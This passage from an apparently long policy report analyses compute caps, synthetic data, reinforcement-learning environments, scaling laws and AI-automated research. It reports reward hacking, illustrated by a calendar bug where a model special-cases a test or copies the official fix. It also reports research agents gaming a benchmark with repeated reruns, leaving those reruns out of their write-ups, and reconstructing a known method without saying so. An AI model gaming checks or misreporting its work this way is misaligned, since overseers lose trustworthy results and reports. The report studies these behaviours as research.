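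Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data may make little difference, even for private data. In the Llama 3 example, generation added 0.2% to the total, while the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. Requiring providers to disclose the source of the data may be more informative. According to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, providers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models, and name those models.

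### Stockpiles and outside suppliers

Synthetic data stays useful after it is made, so developers could keep preparing for frontier training during a pause. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed ways for the US government to slow AI development, including a temporary pause in which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. The group, which forecasts AI progress, warned that companies might generate data during the pause and save it for later training. They could also pay an outside firm to generate and grade data, which would look like ordinary customer use, or keep records of their customers' conversations with their models.

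To close these routes, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from others and not to train on customer data or any other records of customer use. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance, and whistleblowers could report violations.

These measures would be easier to enforce for a private purchase, which leaves a record of contracts and payments, than for a dataset that anyone can download. Once a shared facility published its synthetic text, copies could spread across the web, and a developer might collect them along with other web text.

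## How do reinforcement-learning environments carry over to larger models?

A reinforcement-learning environment stores tasks, and every model that trains on it makes its own attempts at them. A future model can therefore find solutions that no earlier model found, whereas synthetic text contains only what its generator was able to write. This requires that the tasks still challenge the new model and that the software scores its attempts correctly.

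### How a model learns from a task

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for Epoch AI. They define an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine their effects. In a coding environment, the model might edit files and run commands on a simulated computer. Each task adds a starting state, a prompt that gives the goal, and a grader (usually a program) that scores the result. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one task.

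Suppose a calendar program wrongly rejects 29 February 2000. Training on this bug would work as follows:

1. The software loads the program's code from just before its developers fixed the bug, and gives the model a user's bug report.
2. The model makes 16 separate attempts. In each one it reads files, runs commands and edits the code until it submits a fix.
3. The grader runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. An attempt that meets both conditions scores 1, and any other scores 0.
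4. The training algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

If every attempt gets the same score, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure is:

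1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is almost 100% if p is 50%, but only 39% if p is 3% and 15% if p is 1%. It is also 15% if p is 99%, so a model learns from a task that has become too easy as rarely as from one that is nearly impossible.

### Building and checking environments

To build environments for coding tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports and their fixes from GitHub, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). After filtering them, it had an AI agent install the necessary software and get the tests running. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. The human fix shows that the task is solvable, even if no current model can solve it.

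For more general tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, an agent built the whole environment. It filled a database with information from the web, wrote tools for searching it, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a program to check answers. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the solution or the checking program. It then made the task harder and repeated the process. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its own model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter also discards some good tasks, because a model with a true success rate of 1% on a task will fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time.

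The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted models to solve a task at a similar rate, at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If no model solved a task, they worried that it might be impossible, unless a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

Their greatest concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In the calendar example, a model could add a special case for 29 February 2000, or copy the official fix if the project's later history was still on the simulated computer. Training would then reinforce the cheating. Builders can test other leap years and delete the later history, but only if they anticipate these tricks or notice them in the model's attempts. One founder said that making a grader robust took many rounds of revision.

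| Step | Main resources |
|---|---|
| Collect code and data, or copy a website | people or AI agents, ordinary processors |
| Write the task and its grader | people with subject knowledge, or AI agents |
| Run the reference solution and the tests | ordinary processors |
| Measure how often a model succeeds | AI chips to run the model, ordinary processors to run the tests |
| Look for ways to cheat | people, AI chips for further attempts |

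### What it costs to check ten thousand tasks

Measuring the success rate takes the most AI compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an average of about 20,000 tokens per attempt for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks. With 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, a model would produce 3.2 billion tokens. If it uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, the compute is:

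2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A shared facility with a thousand H100s could do this job in 10 minutes at 40% of the chips' peak speed. At the slower rate implied by the REWIRE dataset, it would take an hour and a half. Mechanize reports that attempts at newer tasks average about 100,000 tokens, which would raise the total compute to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. None of this compute would count towards MIRI's limits, because it is inference.

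Human labour costs far more than compute. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. Renting the chips for the 20,000-token check would cost less than $5,000. Even at the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize quotes for Grok 4, the check would cost $48,000. Free compute would save a team of human task writers very little, but it would matter more to a team that used AI agents to write the tasks.

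Users could also test the tasks by training on them. Updating the same model once on all 3.2 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would therefore allow about a hundred rounds of attempts and updates.

### How many environments exist, and what they cost

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of prompts |
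|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real search tools | written by AI |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | real software projects | taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real coding tool | taken from the internet |
| General tasks | 4,417 | built by AI | written by AI |

At the prices above, 85,000 tasks would have cost between $17 million and $170 million. DeepSeek's agents did much of the work instead.

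American companies buy many of their environments. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

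Prime Intellect runs a large public hub for environments and has offered bounties for new ones, including one based on the NanoGPT speedrun that produced Muon. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) gathered 146 public libraries containing about 15,000 environments, mostly for older kinds of reinforcement learning such as control problems. Some of the libraries contain many nearly identical tasks, so the count is a poor measure of variety.

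The variety of training tasks seems to matter a great deal. When DeepSeek trained an early version of V3.2 only on the general tasks, the model improved substantially on three tests of tool use. A version trained only on code and search tasks didn't improve on those tests, although DeepSeek had far more code and search tasks than general ones.

### Forecasting large reinforcement-learning runs

Developers have less experience with scaling laws for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published the first large study, which used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. Its success rate, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

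R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before training, C the compute used so far, and A the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02 either way, so the method can't separate two recipes whose ceilings differ by less than that. It can detect larger effects, such as the rise in the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when the model's last layer used more precise numbers.

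Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look best in short runs do worse in long ones. Small batches and short answers gave faster progress at first but lower performance ceilings. Comparing methods after a few hours could mislead a facility's users, though fitting the whole learning curve reduces this risk.

The paper doesn't give the compute in FLOP, but a GB200 chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 10 to 40% of that speed, the longest run used between 0.9 and 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP and probably exceeded MIRI's post-training limit. The researchers tested the parts of their recipe in 16,000-hour runs, which used between 1.4 and 5.8 × 10²² FLOP and would have been allowed with approval. The entire study would take a thousand H100s about six weeks.

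These reinforcement-learning forecasts extrapolate over a much smaller range of compute than pre-training forecasts do. Meta extrapolated 3,800-fold to choose the size of Llama 3, while Khatri and colleagues extrapolated two- to threefold within a single run. A frontier developer would want to predict how a larger model will respond before training it at all.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, came closer to this. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes on the same set of about 50,000 mathematics problems. On a graph with logarithmic axes, each model's error rate fell along a nearly straight line as compute increased. The slope, k, depended on the number of parameters, N:

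k = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

Here K_max is the steepest possible slope, and N₀ is the model size that reaches half of it. The formula, fitted to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, accurately predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. The same formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. However, the prediction extended to a model only 2.25 times larger than the largest one used in the fit, and the slope gives the rate of improvement but not the starting point.

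*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss after pre-training strongly predicts its performance after reinforcement learning, especially when the reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute. A developer could therefore combine a forecast of the loss with small reinforcement-learning runs to help predict a larger model's performance. The longest successful extrapolation, up to a hundredfold in compute, comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studied agents that play two video games, not language models.

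Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the frontier model's success rate rose smoothly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps, and that the model also improved on tasks outside the training set. Meta didn't say whether it had predicted these gains from smaller models. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate even how fast it is growing. The known figures suggest a rapid increase. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of pre-training compute, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost.

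### One set of tasks, several models

Tan and colleagues' experiment also shows that one set of tasks can improve models whose sizes differ by a factor of 144. With the total number of training samples fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting, in which a model learns the particular problems it trains on and does worse on new ones.

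Two other studies found that environments carry over between models. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks that each combined several environments and took at most 14 actions. All three improved on combinations they hadn't seen. The two larger models also improved on tasks of up to 28 actions, while the smallest got worse at the longer tasks late in training. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) used a Qwen model to select environments from a pool of 200, then trained a model from a different family on the selection. The results suggest that a small model can help choose environments for others, but neither study tested a model near frontier size.

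Companies already reuse the reinforcement-learning environments they buy. SemiAnalysis describes website replicas as one-time purchases that serve future models too. Developers also keep earlier models' attempts at tasks and use them as training data.

### Tasks that become too easy

An environment loses value as models master its tasks. Barber and Denain report that a developer might discard a task once a model solves it about 70% of the time. Khatri and colleagues removed problems with success rates of 90% or more during training, which raised the ceiling on performance. A larger model usually starts with a higher success rate, so it would run out of useful tasks in an old set sooner.

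Builders can prepare for this by keeping tasks that are still too hard. DeepSeek's test with the human fix can confirm, without a strong model, that such a task is solvable. They can also make old environments harder. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) repeatedly added requirements to existing tasks, which lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark from 91.24 to 35.44. Three weaker models then learned more by imitating attempts at the harder tasks than at the originals.

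Another option is to combine existing environments into new ones. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.2 on a set of benchmarks before training, 50.4 after training on 300 separate environments, and 50.8 after training on combinations of just 50. The gains are small, but they suggest that researchers can expand a stock of environments without building new ones from scratch.

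Graders may carry over to larger models less well than tasks do. A model that is better at finding solutions may also be better at finding loopholes, so a grader that a small model failed to exploit could still fail when a frontier model trains on it. A developer that downloaded a facility's environments would have to check them again with its own model. The checks would take little compute, but people would again have to repair the graders.

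### Narrow gains

Training on mathematics problems improved all of Tan and colleagues' models at mathematics but only marginally in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues argue that training mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. A strategy that helps with mathematics can then displace one that another subject requires.

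Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curves predicted later performance well in mathematics but were often wrong for coding and planning.

A facility's users could therefore use small models to show that an environment teaches its own subject, and probably that a larger model would learn the subject too. Predicting the environment's side effects would be much harder. Qwen and Gemma reacted differently to the same problems despite their similar sizes (14 and 12 billion parameters), so a frontier developer would have to train its own model to find out what the side effects are.

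## How fast would capabilities advance if only large runs were capped?

If states capped every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI proposes, models could still improve as researchers found better methods, data and environments. Because of these improvements, together called software progress, developers need less training compute each year to reach the same performance. How far models would advance under a cap depends on how fast software progress has been and whether it would keep that pace without the growth in compute that has accompanied it.

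### From threefold to tenfold a year

The usual historical figure is threefold a year, from a 2024 study of pre-training by Anson Ho and colleagues. Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold, tenfold or twentyfold depending on the method, and Aaron Scher of MIRI guessed twentyfold. When Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in 2026, his best guess was tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

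The data behind all these figures are poor. Researchers compare released models' training compute, benchmark scores and release dates, but companies often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay difficult long enough to show a long trend. One method is to pick a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls. Only a handful of models perform at each level, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold improvement every month, or about 244-million-fold (5¹²) a year.

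The other common method fits a statistical model to the whole dataset, so its estimate depends on the model's assumptions. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Most estimates also miss much of the progress from post-training, where a single new technique can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. But companies also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

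Ho still thinks the rate is several-fold a year, because estimates from different methods agree to that extent. A direct comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on the MMLU exam, which implies an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

A rate of tenfold a year is harder to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho suspects that better data and scale-dependent methods explain much of the gap. Gains from scale-dependent methods stop growing when run size is fixed, so even an accurate historical rate may be too high under a cap.

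### How the ideas model works

The historical estimates also come from years in which developers' experimental compute was growing quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if that growth slowed. They borrowed a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor that converts training compute into effective compute. E is experimental compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed, and if λ is 0.5, doubling E raises it by 41%. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

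growth rate of A ∝ E^λ/A^β

When E is fixed, every gain in A makes the next percentage gain slower. When E is growing, more experiments offset the increasing difficulty. If A grows too fast, the difficulty catches up and slows it down, and if A grows too slowly, the extra compute speeds it up. Eventually the two effects balance and A grows at a steady rate:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

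For example, if λ and β are equal and experimental compute triples every year, algorithmic efficiency eventually triples every year too. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute would eventually halve the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, when compute grows as fast as it has recently, algorithmic efficiency gets halfway to its new growth rate within months.

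Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while spending on R&D compute also grew exponentially. In the forecasting model, time horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. OpenAI expected its compute to grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the forecast date for completing month-long tasks half the time is delayed from 2029 to 2033, and the date for completing them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

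### What the Llama and Qwen test can show

If the theory is right, models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line when the logarithm of their time horizon is plotted against the logarithm of their training compute, and the slope should be the same for different model families. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 91% of the variation left unexplained by the starting levels, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data.

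The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive. The experiment shows how effective compute turns into longer time horizons, but it doesn't test the part of the theory that matters most for a compute cap, which is that experimental compute drives algorithmic efficiency. It also doesn't give values for β and λ.

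The equation also has no term for researchers, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. If such a feedback loop began, the model would no longer be accurate.

The recent trend may be a sign that the assumption is weakening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, roughly half the 2019–2025 figure. The ideas model can explain this only if the growth rate of compute also nearly doubled. Otherwise something else, such as AI labour, is speeding up research.

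### Five years at 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose that no training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP for five years, and that software progress starts at the historical pace of threefold a year. If the pace never slows, the total gain is:

3⁵ = 243

The largest permitted run would then have an effective compute of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, meaning it would match a run of that size that used the methods available when the cap began.

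Now suppose that experimental compute stays flat and that β and λ are both 1. A^(1−β) is then 1, so dA/dt is constant, and research adds the same amount to A every year instead of multiplying it. Threefold a year corresponds to an initial growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, so after t years:

A = 1 + 1.1t

After five years the gain is about 6.5-fold, so the largest permitted run has an effective compute of 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows the exponents well. The gain would be 14-fold if β were 0.5 and 3.5-fold if β were 2.

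The table repeats both calculations for the range of starting rates that Ho considers plausible.

| Starting pace | Gain after five years at a constant pace | Gain with flat experimental compute (β = λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 32 | 4.5 |
| 3-fold a year | 243 | 6.5 |
| 10-fold a year | 100,000 | 12.5 |
| 50-fold a year | 310 million | 21 |

Uncertainty about the starting rate changes the result by a factor of almost ten million if the pace stays constant, but by less than a factor of five if experimental compute stays flat. Under these assumptions, the growth of experimental compute affects the result far more than the current rate of progress does.

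Experimental compute could keep growing under a run-size limit, because developers could keep buying chips for experiments below the limit. They could also run experiments on the compute they would otherwise have used for final training runs, but this would add little, since final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. If λ and β are equal, keeping up a pace of threefold a year requires experimental compute to triple every year too, reaching 243 times its starting level after five years.

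The flat case is closer to a world where a shared facility does all the research with a fixed number of chips. That facility would also start with much less compute than the industry uses today. If it had a tenth of the experimental compute behind the threefold pace and λ were 1, progress would start at a tenth of the speed, and the gain after five years would be only about 1.5-fold.

### Could AI researchers make up for scarce compute?

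Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version of the model with research labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour (L) relative to experimental compute (E). If E is flat but L keeps growing, A can keep growing too. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but a company could run many more AI agents within a few months if it had the chips. Better software could also make each agent more capable, or let the same chips run more of them.

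This creates a feedback loop, and whether it accelerates depends on the returns to software R&D. The returns are 1 if doubling cumulative research effort would double algorithmic efficiency. In the model, they equal λ/β. If only labour matters and it grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates when the returns are above 1 and slows down when they are below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that these estimates assume software progress of only threefold a year. Ho agrees in his review for Epoch AI that tenfold progress would raise the estimates several-fold, which would make a runaway loop look much more likely.

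But Ho thinks the same estimates exaggerate the role of research effort, because they count gains from scaling up a few scale-dependent methods as gains from research. He leans against an extreme acceleration, although he sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of AI research being automated. He adds that the argument applies less well to improvements in data, so companies might still progress rapidly by building better reinforcement-learning environments.

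The result depends heavily on α, the weight of labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With flat experimental compute, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, and a tenfold increase takes 66 times as much. Progress then accelerates only if the returns to software R&D exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If labour grows in proportion to A, and β and λ still equal 1, using this weight in the five-year calculation gives a 16-fold gain. AI researchers would therefore more than double the 6.5-fold gain, but the total would remain far below 243-fold.

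AI labour also runs on chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis from the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that more compute means both more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. He concludes that the United States, with about nine times as much AI compute as China, has room to slow down. He expects a compute advantage to bring increasing advantages in speed and manpower as AI improves. In a facility with a fixed number of chips, though, chips that run agents are unavailable for experiments. Unless the facility also limited inference, its users could run agents elsewhere and keep its chips for training.

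### A test of inventing a training method

The argument about AI researchers depends on agents being able to find useful new methods, not just implement them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for Epoch AI by asking two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

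On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that came from gaming the test, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved that 15% by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and by Fable 5's own description its reruns had no other purpose. It said very little about them when it wrote up its results, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely.

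Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them.

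Lack of compute was probably not the main obstacle. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, each model had about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for all its experiments, less than half of MIRI's monitoring threshold. A shared facility with a thousand H100s could supply the same 3,000 GPU-hours in three hours. But Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they say that recent models do far better on this task than models from a year earlier would have. The result is better evidence of what AI models could do as researchers in autumn 2026 than of what they could do in the later years of a five-year cap.

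### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

Agents do better at the more routine parts of research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex tasks that involved writing inference code.

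Researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate might be lower for research work in general. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has other bottlenecks.

Even uneven help from AI agents could matter a good deal for work under a run-size limit. A team that trains hundreds of small models needs someone to start the runs, notice failures and compare results, and agents are already fairly good at watching over training. They could make a fixed supply of chips more productive by reducing the time chips sit idle after failed jobs, though this gain would end once the chips were always busy.

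### What is speeding up research at Anthropic?

The best evidence about AI's effect on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

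Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But training compute is only part of development compute, and Tadepalli thinks the rest explains much of the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of progress, whereas labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to do so alone. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

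If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration at Anthropic depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments, and a facility with a fixed supply couldn't repeat it just by using the same AI agents. He concludes that the evidence favours regulations that restrict R&D compute, which a limit on run size doesn't do.

### Projections for limits on development compute

The AI Futures Project has modelled several such restrictions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers entirely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The group moved its forecasts earlier after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so the forecasts are subject to some of the same uncertainty about how much AI itself contributed.

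*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company spend at most 15% of its compute on making models more capable. It estimates that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI research done by AI rapidly accelerates, by roughly a year. The cap covers training, experiments to improve algorithms and data, data generation, and the AI agents that help with any of these. It would therefore restrict nearly all the work that a limit on run size would not.

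A year is a modest delay for so large a cut. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the limit, so a 15% cap would reduce that research to less than a quarter of its earlier level. But the cap is a share of the company's total compute, which can grow. If that total doubled every year, capabilities research would return to its earlier level in about two years. A facility with a fixed number of chips wouldn't have this growth. Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough and say that they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

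In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project modelled a stricter division of compute, with at least 70% for serving customers, at least 25% for published safety research and the remaining 5% for capabilities. The projection assumes that the rule begins only when AI has fully automated software engineering, and that the safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective allowance. The group found that a constant percentage causes most of the delay while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to slow the later, more dangerous stages.

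Another option is to restrict AI labour instead of compute, by making companies wait for a set period before using a new model in their own AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The projected delay is longer for the later milestone because research by then depends more on AI.

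### Why a six-week delay might cost only days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. This is the closest real example of a developer holding back a large run without stopping its experiments. Lifland estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay.

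The main assumption is that research continues during the delay. Six weeks of software progress makes training 13% more efficient if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 30% more efficient if it grows tenfold. The delayed run can use those improvements from the start, so the finished model should be better than the one Anthropic would otherwise have trained. Meanwhile, the company can keep improving its existing models through post-training and use them as research assistants. It can also run more experiments on the chips set aside for the large run.

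The estimate is therefore a poor guide to a lasting cap. Anthropic will still train its large model, which will benefit from six weeks of improvements. Under a permanent limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, those improvements would help only runs up to that size, and the company would lose whatever a larger run adds. The two cases would be alike if states later lifted the limit, because developers could then apply several years of small-scale research to their first large run, much as Anthropic can apply six weeks of it in January.

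## When does a shared facility subsidize future frontier training?

A shared facility can subsidize frontier training without training anything large itself, by making a later large run cheaper or better. A facility with a thousand H100s would need 40 years for a single run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But a developer with far more chips could benefit from the facility's computing time, from having its own chips free while the facility runs the developer's experiments, or from what other users discover.

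### Grants, freed chips and spillovers

Giving computing time to a frontier developer is the simplest subsidy and probably the least important. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, a year's use of the whole facility is worth $13 million to $26 million, or at most about 0.05% of the $50 billion OpenAI committed to spending on compute in 2026.

A grant can also free the developer's own chips. If a company moves its scaling experiments to the facility, it frees a similar number of chip-hours on its own cluster, even if every experiment stays below the run-size limit. While the cap is in force, the company can't legally use those chip-hours for a large run, but it can generate synthetic data for later, or serve more customers and save the revenue to buy chips. A company in a country outside the agreement could use the freed chips for a frontier run immediately. Inspectors who checked only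 the size of runs at the facility would not detect any of these uses.

The size of the grant limits both of these benefits, because a company that receives 10²¹ FLOP can free only about 10²¹ FLOP of its own. Spillovers, the benefits of research to people who didn't carry it out, have no such limit. A developer that has never used the facility can read a paper, download a dataset or hire the person who made it. The discovery takes the same amount of compute however large the runs that later use it. Muon was first used to set speedrun records, and Moonshot later used it in a run at least 250,000 times larger.

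Freed chips and spillovers are indirect subsidies, since the facility's own chips never work on the frontier model.

### When a discovery becomes a subsidy

Whether a spillover saves a frontier developer anything depends first on additionality, the share of supported research that would not have happened without the support. If another laboratory would have published the same method in the same month, the facility saved the developer nothing.

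Developers must also have access to the result, enough chips for a large run, and engineers who can make the method work at a scale that nobody at the facility could test.

Finally, large runs have to become possible again while the method is still useful. The cap could expire, a state could withdraw from it, or someone could violate it. Under the MIRI draft, large runs could resume quickly because existing chips would keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a state openly broke the agreement, others might have little time to respond. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

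### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a facility gives 10²¹ FLOP to a project that finds a training method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1. Some years later, a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The expected saving is:

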